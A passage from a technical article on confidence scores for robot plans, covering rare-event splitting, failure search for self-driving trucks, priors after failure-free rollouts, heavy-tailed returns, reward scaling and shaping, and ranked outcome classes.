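2. Save the complete state of the simulator at the moment each of them does so.
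3. Start 1,000 new rollouts from copies of these saved states, with fresh random draws, and record the fraction that come within 3 metres.
4. Repeat from the new saved states and record the fraction that end in contact.
5. Multiply the three fractions to get the crash probability, then multiply that by the average shortfall of the crashes to get the LPM.

If each fraction is 0.1, the product is 0.001. Each stage has about 100 successes, so the relative standard error is about 16% if the stages are independent. With 3,000 ordinary rollouts, the error would be 58%, because only about three of them would crash.

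*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) distinguishes this version, with fixed levels, from an adaptive one that sets each level from the rollouts so far, typically so that a fixed fraction of them, the most advanced, is kept. Both versions need a simulator that can save and restore everything that affects the future, including the planner's memory if the robot replans at every step.

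The method depends on the measure of progress. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), which applies the technique to financial derivatives, uses a function that rises as a path approaches the rare event. Distance works for a pedestrian who is crossing slowly, but not for a child who runs out from behind a parked van. The truck may also be close to hundreds of harmless pedestrians, and the algorithm will keep copying those encounters. Because copies share a history, if the few survivors of an early stage all approached from one side, the later stages may never include a crash from the other. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines a form of splitting with adaptive importance sampling to cover several kinds of failure.

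### Searching for failures

An algorithm can also search for failures without estimating how often they occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Only an estimate of the probability can be used directly in the score.

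Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated another vehicle cutting in front of the truck and added noise to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. There were no collisions in 2,000 ordinary episodes, which took 26 hours. By the rule of three, the collision rate under this noise could still be as high as 0.15%.

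They then tried two search methods. Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent by trial and error to choose the noise, with a reward for causing a collision and a higher reward for using likelier noise. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the noise patterns that brought the vehicles closest together, then samples new patterns and repeats. After training, each method ran 300 episodes:

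| Method | Episodes with a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollouts | 0% | none found | not applicable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 94.6% | $0.023 | -2870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 3.1% | $0.518 | -1491 |

The 94.6% measures how well the search finds collisions, not how dangerous the truck is. The gap in log-probability is so large that the noise behind the stress-testing collisions would probably almost never occur under the noise model, so those collisions would add almost nothing to the LPM. Combining the 300 stress-testing episodes with the 2,000 ordinary ones without weights would give a meaningless failure rate of 12%.

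Diffusion-based sampling found failures that were more likely and more varied than those from stress testing, which tended towards mode collapse, where a search keeps finding variations on one failure. Warner and colleagues classified four of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling as unavoidable, because avoiding them required harder braking than the truck could manage, and five as planner failures. Ten more episodes were near misses. The noise model set a limit on how bad the sensors may be and was not based on measurements of real sensors, and nobody has yet compared the simulated failures with real driving.

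A search is still useful for computing a score. It can find failures even when every ordinary rollout is clean, and if those failures are possible under the world model, the score can't be exactly 1. The largest loss it finds can help in choosing L, although the true worst loss may be larger. Its results can also guide an importance-sampling proposal. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model to the test results and uses it both to look for failures and to estimate their probability.

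### A prior on the failure rate

The remaining option needs no extra rollouts. Before the simulation, the designer chooses a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is already known about the failure rate. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which is equivalent to having already seen a failures in a + b runs. After N rollouts without a failure, the expected failure rate is a/(a + b + N). Both partial moments are proportional to a probability, so this expected rate gives the right UPM and LPM for the next run.

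*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a prior with a = b = 1, which makes all failure rates equally likely before any rollouts. After 25 rollouts without a failure, the expected rate is 1/27, or 3.7%. Two other priors are also often considered neutral, but they give very different scores with so little data. The table uses a shortfall of 100,000.

| Prior (a, b) | Expected failure rate after 25 clean rollouts | Score |
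|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), as a limiting case | 0% | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.9% | -0.59 |
| (1, 1) | 3.7% | -0.77 |
| (1, 999) | 0.098% | 0.67 |

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude from similar comparisons that no prior is really neutral when the data contain no failures. They recommend an informative prior, such as the last one in the table, based on whatever evidence exists. But that prior gave a score of 0.67 before the first rollout, and 25 rollouts without a failure changed it by less than 0.01. The score reflects the designer's earlier beliefs almost entirely, so a user would need to know what those beliefs were based on.

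They also argue against replacing the expected rate with a cautious upper limit. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Setting the false-positive rate at the upper limit given by the rule of three implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while the expected rate from an informed prior implied 5.3%, so the cautious assumption made the illness look less likely. Similarly, planning with a cautious crash rate could keep a truck full of medical supplies at the depot when the delay is the greater danger.

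Safety engineers often prefer caution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a method that needs only partial knowledge from the assessor, such as the probability that the software meets its target. The method then finds the prior that fits this knowledge but gives the most pessimistic result. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) extends it to different types of failure. If the assessor initially thought one type might be impossible, a single failure of that type can be strong evidence that the software is substantially unreliable.

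### What to report beside the score

The software should always report the failure probability and the worst loss beside the score. It should give the failure probability with an upper limit and the number of rollouts used to estimate it. It should also indicate whether the worst loss was seen in a rollout, found by a search or assumed, because these are different kinds of evidence.

After 1,000 clean rollouts of the pedestrian example, the report could read: "The truck hit nobody in 1,000 simulated runs. At 95% confidence, it would hit someone in at most 0.3% of such runs. If the worst accident would return -100,000, as the designers assume, the score is between 0.25 and 1." A dispatcher who would not accept a 0.3% chance of hitting someone can keep the truck at the depot or ask for more rollouts, whatever the score.

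## When returns have heavy tails

In the pedestrian example, every crash returned -100,000, so the crash rate was enough to calculate the LPM. Losses from real accidents vary. Most may be small, a few may be a hundred times as large, and one may exceed all the others combined. Such losses have a heavy tail. They make the score hard to estimate even when the rollouts contain plenty of failures, and in extreme cases the score does not exist.

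Let X = max(z* - Z, 0) be the shortfall of a run. A heavy tail here means that the probability of a large shortfall falls only as a power of its size:

P(X > x) ≈ C x^(-a)

C is a constant and a is the tail index (distinct from the order, α). A smaller index means a heavier tail. With a = 1.5, a shortfall ten times as large is only 10^1.5, or about 32, times as rare. Under a bell curve, a shortfall that large would practically never happen. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) illustrates the difference with 10,000 random draws from each distribution. The bell-curve draws span less than 10, while those from a distribution with index 1.5 reach about 400. The margins above the threshold have their own tail index.

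### Where heavy tails come from

Returns in the original truck problem have no heavy tail. The problem has a finite number of states and bounded rewards, and very long runs are exponentially rare as long as a run always has some chance of ending. Fairly small changes to the problem can produce a heavy tail.

Suppose the truck may have to wait at a closed road. If the road is equally likely to reopen at every step, long waits are still exponentially rare. But a road that has been closed for a long time probably has a serious problem, which makes it less likely to reopen at the next step. If a road that has been closed for t steps reopens at the next step with probability about 1.5/t, the probability of waiting longer than t steps falls like t^(-1.5). Each step of waiting loses 100 points, so the return has a lower tail with index 1.5.

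Cascading damage also produces a heavy lower tail. If a fire spreads with probability 0.35 and doubles the damage each time, the tail index is log(1/0.35)/log 2, or about 1.5. With a probability of 0.5, the index would be exactly 1. Rewards that grow with survival time can produce a heavy upper tail. If a survey drone earns 4% more each step and has a 6% chance per step of being lost, the index of its upper tail is log(1/0.94)/log 1.04, or about 1.6.

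Single rewards can also have heavy tails, as in insurance and finance. *On solutions of the distributional Bellman equation* (Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel, 2022) proves that the discounted return then has the same tail index, a, as the rewards. Discounting doesn't thin the tail, because one huge loss can dominate the whole return. If the reward has the same distribution at every step and the discount factor is γ, a very large loss is 1/(1 - γ^a) times as likely for the whole return as for a single reward. With γ = 0.95 and a = 1.5, it is 13.5 times as likely.

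Reinforcement learning researchers now study heavy-tailed rewards in many settings. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers them in general decision problems, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers them in training language models from human feedback. Most of this work is about learning a good policy, for which the mean return is enough, but the score needs both partial moments.

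### When the score exists

The average of X^α can be written as an integral over the tail:

E[X^α] = α ∫ from 0 to ∞ of x^(α-1) P(X > x) dx

If a tail follows a power law with index a, the integrand for the partial moment of order α on that side eventually behaves like x^(α-a-1), so the moment is finite only if a is greater than α. The Omega ratio uses partial moments of order 1, so it needs a tail index above 1. Perelló gives the equivalent condition that the probability density must fall faster than 1/x², since the exponent of the density is one more than the tail index.

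| Lower tail index | Upper tail index | LPM | UPM | Order-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 1 | above 1 | finite | finite | the usual formula |
| 1 or less | above 1 | infinite | finite | -1 |
| above 1 | 1 or less | finite | infinite | 1 |
| 1 or less | 1 or less | infinite | infinite | undefined |

The scores of -1 and 1 are the formula's limits as one moment grows and the other stays fixed. They hold at every threshold, so the confidence profile is flat. A robot that succeeds in 99.99% of runs would score -1 at every threshold if its rare failures had a tail index of 0.9. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) describes the same problem in finance, where an infinite expected shortfall is hard to interpret as the capital a bank should hold in reserve.

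The software will never print an infinite LPM, because any finite list of returns has a finite average. With a tail index of 0.9, ten times as many rollouts typically raise the estimated LPM by only about 29%, so the score drifts towards -1 too slowly for a user to notice. If both moments are infinite, the score never settles, and its value depends on which side produced the most extreme run.

Israelsen and colleagues list long tails among the features that partial moments capture. But the score uses the two order-1 partial moments, which are both finite only when the mean is finite, so it handles heavy tails no better than the mean does. It handles them better than the Sharpe ratio, which needs a finite variance and therefore a tail index above 2. Order-2 partial moments also need an index above 2, so squaring the margins does not help. Order-0 partial moments always exist because they only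 count runs.

### How slowly the estimate improves

When the tail index a is between 1 and 2, the LPM is finite but the variance of the shortfall is infinite. The usual standard error, which shrinks like n^(-1/2) for n rollouts, therefore doesn't apply. The largest of n shortfalls grows roughly like n^(1/a), and averaging divides it by n, so the error shrinks only like n^(1/a - 1).

| Tail index | Error shrinks like | Extra rollouts for ten times the accuracy |
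|---|---|---|
| above 2 | n^(-1/2) | 100 times as many |
| 1.5 | n^(-1/3) | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | n^(-1/5) | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | n^(-1/11) | 100 billion times |

Perelló finds that standard errors for partial moments are below about 15% with only 145 monthly returns, but the calculation assumes a bell curve. A better estimator can't restore the usual rate. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, show that every estimator does essentially no better than the slow rate on some distribution with infinite variance.

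### Why a typical sample looks too good

Suppose the truck carries fuel instead of doughnuts. It still arrives with a return of +500 in 90% of runs. In the other 10%, a fire causes a shortfall of at least 500 below a threshold of 0, with a tail index of 1.5:

P(X > x) = 0.1 × (500/x)^1.5, for x of 500 or more

The average shortfall from a fire is 1500, equal to the shortfall from every capture in the toy distribution, so the UPM is again 450, the LPM 150 and the score 0.5. But half of all fires cause a shortfall of less than 800, and a tenth of the LPM comes from fires with a shortfall of more than 50,000, which happen in one run out of 10,000.

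In a typical batch of 1,000 rollouts, the worst of about 100 fires causes a loss of roughly 14,000. Fires with larger losses account for 19% of the true LPM, but the batch contains none. The table compares the median batch for three trucks with the same true score. In the last row, the tail index is 1.1, and the smallest loss from a fire is set to 136 to keep the average at 1,500.

| Losses | Typical LPM, 1,000 rollouts | Typical score | Typical score, 10 million rollouts |
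|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1500 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Index 1.5 | 136 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Index 1.1 | 67 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

For a tail index a between 1 and 2, the share of large batches that underestimate the LPM approaches 1/a, which is two thirds for an index of 1.5 and 91% for an index of 1.1. More rollouts make the underestimates smaller but no less common. The estimate is still right on average, because the few batches with a huge fire overestimate the LPM by a lot. About 3.5% of batches of 1,000 contain a fire worse than 100,000, and one such fire lowers the index-1.5 truck's score to about 0.3 or less. A planner that runs a single batch will usually get a confidence score that is too high, and occasionally one that is far too low.

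With a heavy upper tail, typical samples underestimate the UPM, so the score is usually too low, which is safer than a score that is too high.

### Bounded returns

Simulated returns usually have no infinite moments, because the horizon and the reward function limit how bad a run can be. If no reward exceeds K in magnitude, a discounted return cannot exceed K/(1 - γ) in magnitude. All the moments then exist, and the score is defined at every order.

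The objection that returns are bounded is correct but doesn't help with estimation. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, point out that a bounded tail and an unbounded one look almost the same until the observations come close to the bound. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) gives an example. Past death tolls from pandemics suggest an infinite mean, which is impossible because the world's population is finite.

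Suppose a fire can subtract at most 5 million points. This limit lowers the true LPM only from 150 to 149. A fire reaches it once in ten million runs, so until the sample is about that large, the estimate behaves as if there were no limit. The variance is now finite, and the true standard error for 1,000 rollouts is about 100. Software that estimated the standard error from a typical batch would report about 20, because the batch lacks the fires responsible for most of the variance.

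If the tail index is below 1, the score also depends largely on the bound. With an index of 0.5, for example, quadrupling a distant bound roughly doubles the LPM. Someone then has to justify the choice of bound, just as they would have to justify the assumed worst loss when no rollout fails.

### Clipping and median-of-means

The easiest way to reduce the estimate's variance is to clip the shortfalls, counting any above a cap B as B. Clipping always makes the expected LPM too small, by P(X > B) × B/(a - 1) for a power-law tail. With 1,000 rollouts of the fuel truck, a cap of 50,000 gives an expected LPM of 140 with a standard error of 30. A cap of 5,000 halves the standard error to 15 but lowers the expected LPM to 118, giving a score of 0.58 instead of 0.5. The user should know the cap, because the score doesn't count any damage beyond it.

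*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) uses a harsher version that counts values beyond the cut-off as zero. With a cut-off of 50,000, this would lower the LPM to 135. The paper lets the cut-off rise with the number of samples so that the bias disappears in the long run. To set the cut-off, the designer needs an upper bound on a moment of order 1 + ε, for some ε between 0 and 1, but usually doesn't have one.

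Median-of-means does not require a cap. It splits the rollouts into k blocks of equal size, averages the shortfalls in each block and takes the median of the k averages. A single very large fire can then distort only one block's average. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that with about 8 log(2/δ) blocks, or 30 for 95% confidence, the method attains the best possible rate up to a constant, but the constant is large. For 1,000 rollouts of the fuel truck, their bound on the error is more than 1,000, while the LPM itself is 150.

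The method also tends to understate the risk. Shortfalls are never negative and a few are enormous, so most block averages, and therefore their median, lie below the true mean. *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation* (2017) demonstrates this on a distribution with index 4, which has a mean of 0.33 and a median of 0.19. The bias is considerable with many small blocks. Larger blocks reduce it because their averages are more symmetric, as *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (2019) explains. For the fuel truck, ten blocks of 100 rollouts typically give an LPM of about 119, and 30 blocks give about 105, for a score of 0.62. The plain average typically gives 136, which is closer to the truth. Median-of-means was designed to limit the influence of extreme values, but here those values are the danger the dispatcher needs to know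 about.

Newer estimators don't change this much. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) describes several that beat the plain average when the variance is finite, including one that, without requiring a known variance, matches the accuracy expected for normally distributed data. But the variance is infinite when the tail index is below 2. According to *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021), truncation and median-of-means lose all their guarantees when the index is below 1. If the LPM is infinite, there is no finite value for any estimator to approximate.

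### Fitting the tail

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate losses larger than any in the sample. It says that for a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high cut-off u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X - u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(-1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the size of the excesses, and the shape ξ sets the weight of the tail. For a heavy tail, ξ = 1/a. If ξ is below 1, the average excess is σ/(1 - ξ), so the shortfalls above the cut-off contribute

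P(X > u) × (u + σ/(1 - ξ))

to the LPM. The smaller shortfalls contribute their ordinary average over all rollouts. If ξ is 1 or more, the fitted LPM is infinite.

Suppose 125 of 10,000 fuel-truck rollouts have a shortfall above 2,000, and the fit gives the correct values, ξ = 0.667 and σ = 1,333. The average excess over 2,000 is 1,333/0.333 = 4,000, so the average shortfall in the tail is 6,000 and the tail contributes 0.0125 × 6,000 = 75 to the LPM. The smaller fires contribute another 75. The LPM is therefore 150, which gives the correct score of 0.5.

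A real fit would be less exact. Maximum likelihood chooses the values that make the data most probable, and with k excesses its usual standard error for the shape is (1 + ξ)/√k. Here that is 0.15, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.96. With σ held fixed, the score is 0.56 at one end of that interval and -0.07 at the other. That range is wide for 10,000 rollouts, but it represents the uncertainty better than a single score of 0.5.

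The cut-off must be high enough for the approximation to hold, but low enough to leave sufficient excesses for estimating the shape. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, choose it with a series of goodness-of-fit tests and use the plain estimate if no cut-off passes. They warn that passing the test doesn't prove that the tail has this form.

Fitting the distribution by matching the mean and variance of the excesses makes it easy to train a neural network on the result. But this fit wouldn't change the LPM estimate, because matching the mean gives back the sample's own average excess. The moment formula also never gives a shape of 0.5 or more, so it can't represent a tail index below 2. An outcome assessment should use maximum likelihood instead.

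Pérez Mendoza and Godin use the tail for a different purpose, to estimate conditional value at risk far beyond the cut-off. They trained networks to hedge a financial option against the worst 0.1% of losses. On 100,000 ordinary test paths, the network trained with the fitted tail and one trained on the raw losses had the same mean error of -1.31. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of option payoffs, the network trained with the fitted tail had a mean error of 10.03, compared with 17.49 for the other network. The advantage persisted when they cut the training paths from 400,000 to 50,000.

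That is encouraging, but neither test involves infinite variance. One simulates a market whose price jumps follow a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail than any power law. The other, a simpler test with a known answer, uses a tail index of 2.5. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same limit theorem to make learned policies safer.

If the designer knows the worst possible shortfall, H, the fit can use it. Taleb and Cirillo stretch the data before fitting, so that the bound moves to infinity. For shortfalls that start near zero, the stretched value is approximately -H log(1 - x/H). With H = 1,000,000, a shortfall of 10,000 becomes 10,050, while one of 900,000 becomes 2.3 million. They fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the stretched data and then convert the result back, which gives a finite average even when ξ is above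 1, although the average then depends heavily on H.

### Diagnostics

A running plot shows the score after each new rollout. The score fluctuates and then settles if the tails are light, but a heavy lower tail makes it rise slowly and then drop suddenly. For example, suppose a fuel truck has an estimated LPM of 136 after 1,000 rollouts. If a fire in the next rollout causes a loss of 100,000, the truck's score falls from 0.54 to 0.31. A late disaster like this may look like a change in the simulator, so it helps to replot the same rollouts in several random orders.

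The software should also report the share of the LPM that comes from the single worst run. For the toy distribution, this is about 1% after 1,000 rollouts and 0.1% after 10,000. For the fuel truck, it is typically 10% and 4% for the same numbers of rollouts. If the LPM is infinite, the share doesn't shrink towards zero as rollouts are added. A large share means that the score depends too much on one run, which can happen because the tail is heavy or just because failures are rare. With one pedestrian crash in 1,000 rollouts, for example, the share is 100%.

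To check whether the tail follows a power law, a designer can plot the fraction of rollouts with a shortfall above x against x, with both axes on logarithmic scales. A power-law tail appears as a straight line with slope -a, where a is the tail exponent. The last few points are unreliable, and the plot won't show a bound on the shortfall until the data get near it.

When the plausible range for ξ includes 1, the data can't show whether the LPM is finite, so the software should withhold the order-1 score. It can still report the success rate and a few loss probabilities, such as "a fire in 10% of runs, and a fire that loses more than 50,000 points in about one run in 10,000".

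## Comparing scores across tasks and reward scales

A dispatcher with one truck and two jobs may want to send the truck on the job with the higher score. That makes sense only if a given score means the same thing for both jobs. But each job may have its own reward function, so the two scores may come from rewards on unrelated scales.

### What leaves the score unchanged

Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by a positive constant c and adds a constant d to the total of every run. Each return Z becomes cZ + d. If the threshold moves in the same way, to cz* + d, the distance between them becomes

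(cZ + d) - (cz* + d) = c(Z - z*).

The shift d disappears, and the factor c cancels in the score at every order. The toy distribution (+500 with probability 0.9, -1500 with probability 0.1) therefore still scores 0.5 if the designer counts reward in tenths of a point or adds 1,000 to every run, as long as the threshold changes to match.

If every return drops by 400 and the threshold stays at 0, the toy returns become +100 and -1900. The UPM is then 90, the LPM is 190 and the score falls from 0.5 to -0.36. The original returns also score -0.36 at a threshold of +400, because the score depends only on the returns' distances from the threshold. Scaling the rewards doesn't change the score when the threshold is 0, but it can at other thresholds. At a threshold of +300, the toy plan scores 0, and doubling the rewards without doubling the threshold raises the score to 0.31.

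Conlon and colleagues object that arbitrarily rescaling the rewards can drastically alter what the score means. This can happen if the threshold stays fixed or if the designer rescales only some of the rewards. For example, doubling the capture penalty cut the toy plan's score to 0.29. Rescaling all the rewards and the threshold by the same factor doesn't change what the score means.

The troublesome reward changes for outcome assessment are those that alter the score without altering the robot's behaviour. They are possible because the score and the optimal policy are different quantities computed from the same rewards, so a change that preserves one may not preserve the other. Designers have good reason to think of rescaling by a positive constant as harmless, since *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that it never changes which policies are optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation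 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which changes to a reward function preserve various quantities derived from it.

### Constants per step and curved scales

Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes the total reward of long runs more than that of short ones. Suppose a truck arrives after five penalised steps in 50% of its runs, for a total reward of +500, and after 12 in 40%, for a total of -200. In the other 10%, the gang catches it after five penalised steps, for a total of -1500. At a threshold of 0, the UPM is 250, the LPM is 230 and the score is 0.04.

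Now the designer adds 20 points per penalised step, which reduces the penalty from 100 to 80. The truck drives the same roads as before, but the returns become +600, +40 and -1400. At a threshold of 0, the score is 0.39. But a threshold of 0 no longer corresponds to a limit of ten steps, so the designer might raise it to 1000 - 80 × 10 = 200, which gives a score of -0.06.

The older version of the truck problem, in which the toy plan returns +995 or -1005, differs far more than that. Every toy run has the same number of penalised steps, so the change shifts every return by 495, and a threshold of +495 would keep the score at 0.5. However, a successful run could then take 505 steps and still meet the threshold. A ten-step limit requires a threshold of +990. Successful runs then have a margin of only 5 points, captures have a shortfall of 1995, and the score is -0.96. A designer therefore cannot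 preserve both the score and the time limit.

Nonlinear transformations also change the score, even if they preserve the ranking of the returns. At a threshold of 0, squaring each return and restoring its sign has the same effect as moving from order 1 to order 2, which put the exposed route ahead of the toy plan. Taking signed square roots instead raises the toy plan's score from 0.5 to 0.68. Only the order-0 score stays the same under every increasing transformation of the return, because it depends only on how many runs meet the threshold.

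Even order 0 fails if the designer applies a nonlinear function to each reward before adding them up. Programmers who train neural networks often clip each reward to between -1 and 1. With clipped rewards, the toy truck's arrivals return 1 - 5 = -4 and its captures return -1 - 5 = -6. A ten-step limit becomes a threshold of 1 - 10 = -9, which the captures also meet, so the score is 1 at every order.

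### Rewards added to speed up learning

A robot that earns a reward only at the goal may wander for a long time before it finds out that the goal is worth reaching. Designers therefore add small rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. Careless shaping can teach the robot to go back and forth collecting the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a move from s to s′ the bonus is

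F = γΦ(s′) - Φ(s),

where γ is the planner's discount factor. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

The proof depends on a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) - Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) - Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) - Φ(s₀).

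The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential of the last state is zero, only -Φ(s₀) remains. This term is the same for every run from the same start, so all their discounted returns shift equally. A user who scored discounted returns could move the threshold by -Φ(s₀) and get exactly the old score.

The shift depends on where the job starts. If the potential is -100 per junction of distance from the goal, a job that starts five junctions away gains 500 points and one that starts nine junctions away gains 900. These two jobs therefore need different threshold adjustments, even if they share a shaped reward function.

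Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that shaping can make a robot prefer the wrong end state when the last potential is not zero. In the example, the robot can move from one state to either of two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the rewards become 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the robot prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including at a time limit. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same condition for end states.

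Some designers break this rule deliberately. With a zero potential at the end, all runs that miss the goal have the same return, so the return doesn't distinguish a near miss from a run that never came close. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero potentials at the end for this reason. That may be sensible for exploration, but it adds different amounts to different runs, so adjusting the threshold can't restore the score.

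The outcome assessment score normally uses undiscounted returns, and for these the cancellation is incomplete even if the last potential is zero. The bonus still contains γ, but the user adds up the bonuses without discounting them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, derive the total:

Φ(s_T) - Φ(s₀) - (1 - γ)[Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_T)]

The last term depends on which states the robot passes through and how long it stays in them. If every potential on the road is -400 and γ is 0.95, each penalised step adds a bonus of 0.05 × 400 = 20 and the final step adds 400. These bonuses always total 400 when discounted, but 400 + 20n when undiscounted, where n is the number of penalised steps. The truck with the late arrivals would then return +1000, +440 or -1000. Moving the threshold by 400 gives a score of 0.39 instead of the original 0.04, even though,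 by Ng and colleagues' theorem, the shaping has not changed the best policy.

In the grid mazes that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used, the effect is large enough that a failed run can score higher than a successful one. The agent has 324 steps to reach a goal worth at most 1 point, γ is 0.99, and the potential rises from -1 at the start to 0 at the goal. By their formula, an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects a total of about 2.04 points, while one that turns on the spot at the start until time runs out collects 3.24. If the designer adds 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end states, the successful run returns about 0.85 and the idle one returns 0. For the planner, these two potentials are almost equivalent, and the small difference comes from the time limit, where the potential isn't zero.

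The simplest way to avoid these problems is to leave the shaping terms out of the recorded returns. The robot can learn from the shaped rewards while the rollouts add up only the original ones. This matters more as shaping gets more complicated. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classic guarantee covers a fixed potential, whereas many current systems revise the shaping during training. Returns from two stages of training may then include different bonuses.

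### Equal scores and unequal stakes

Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor leaves the score unchanged, so the score doesn't reflect the size of the stakes. Suppose the rewards are dollars, and one job returns +$5 or -$15 while another returns +$500,000 or -$1,500,000, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in both cases. Both jobs score 0.5 at a threshold of 0, but the expected shortfall is $1.50 for the first and $150,000 for the second. The same limitation appears in the synthetic cases of Israelsen and colleagues, where outcomes of ±5 and ±25 had the same score. It is a bigger problem when comparing different tasks, because their stakes can differ by any amount.

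Averaging scores over several jobs makes the problem worse. Suppose a depot has 99 small jobs, each with a UPM of 95 and an LPM of 5, and one large job with a UPM of 5,000 and an LPM of 15,000. The small jobs each score 0.9, the large one scores -0.5, and the average is 0.89. Yet if all the rewards are in dollars, the expected total reward for the 100 jobs is $1,090 below their combined thresholds.

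Most reward functions have no shared unit, but if two tasks do share one, the software can show the UPM and LPM themselves, which retain their magnitude.

### Ranked classes of outcomes

Generalized outcome assessment (GOA) removes the reward from the calculation. The user chooses an outcome that matters, such as arrival time or battery level, and the software scores that instead. It has five steps:

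1. Simulate the task N times and record the raw outcome of each run.
2. Group the raw outcomes into classes, so that the user has no preference between outcomes in the same class.
3. Rank the classes from worst to best and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
4. Set the threshold z* to the lowest acceptable class.
5. Compute the discrete partial moments, where P(z) is the fraction of runs in class z:

dUPM = Σ (z - z* + 1) P(z), over classes at or above z*

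dLPM = Σ (z* - z) P(z), over classes below z*

The score is (dUPM - dLPM)/(dUPM + dLPM), again from -1 to 1.

The "+1" is there because many runs can land exactly in the threshold class. Without it, a run that only just succeeded would count as 0, while one that only just failed would count as 1. With it, the classes on either side of the boundary both count as 1, the next ones out count as 2, and so on.

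It also means that the mean no longer fixes the sign of the score. The difference between the two moments is now

dUPM - dLPM = E[z] - z* + P(success),

where success means landing at or above z*. If 60% of runs land in the threshold class and 40% land one class lower, the mean class is below the threshold but the score is +0.2.

For the truck, a dispatcher could use four classes: caught by the gang (1), delivered after more than 15 penalised steps (2), delivered after 11 to 15 (3), and delivered within 10 (4). With the threshold at class 4, the toy plan has a dUPM of 0.9 × 1 and a dLPM of 0.1 × 3, so it scores 0.5. It also scored 0.5 with returns, but this is a coincidence. Changing the reward for arrival or the penalty per step can now affect the score only if it changes how the truck drives.

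A class can combine several outcomes, such as "on time, uncaught and with no damaged doughnuts". Israelsen and colleagues add that the software can instead compute a separate score for each outcome.

The classes must not overlap, and together they must cover every possible outcome. One illustration by Conlon and colleagues breaks both rules. It sorts flights by the number of waypoints reached, into classes of 1-3, 3-5 and 6-8, so a flight that reaches three waypoints falls into two classes and a flight that reaches no waypoints isn't covered.

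### How the choice of classes affects the score

GOA weights every step between neighbouring classes equally, so the score depends on how many classes there are. A robot that succeeds half the time scores 0 with two classes, success and failure. Splitting success into three classes can change its score even if the robot does nothing differently.

| Classes | Where the runs land | dUPM | dLPM | Score |
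|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for failure, one for success | 50% in each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One for failure, three for success | every success in the top class | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three for failure, one for success | every failure in the bottom class | 0.5 | 1.5 | -0.5 |
| One for failure, ten for success | every success in the top class | 5 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

The empty classes cause the change by pushing the occupied class further from the threshold, even though no run lands in them. For the truck, the two classes for late deliveries determine how bad a capture is. Merging them would raise the toy plan's score from 0.5 to 0.64, and adding a third would lower it to 0.38.

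A designer who wanted a better score could therefore add fine distinctions among successes and lump the failures together. With rewards, the designer could raise the bonus for success. The advantage of GOA is that the user can see what the designer has done, because "within five steps" and "within ten steps" are in the user's own terms, while a bonus of 2000 points is not.

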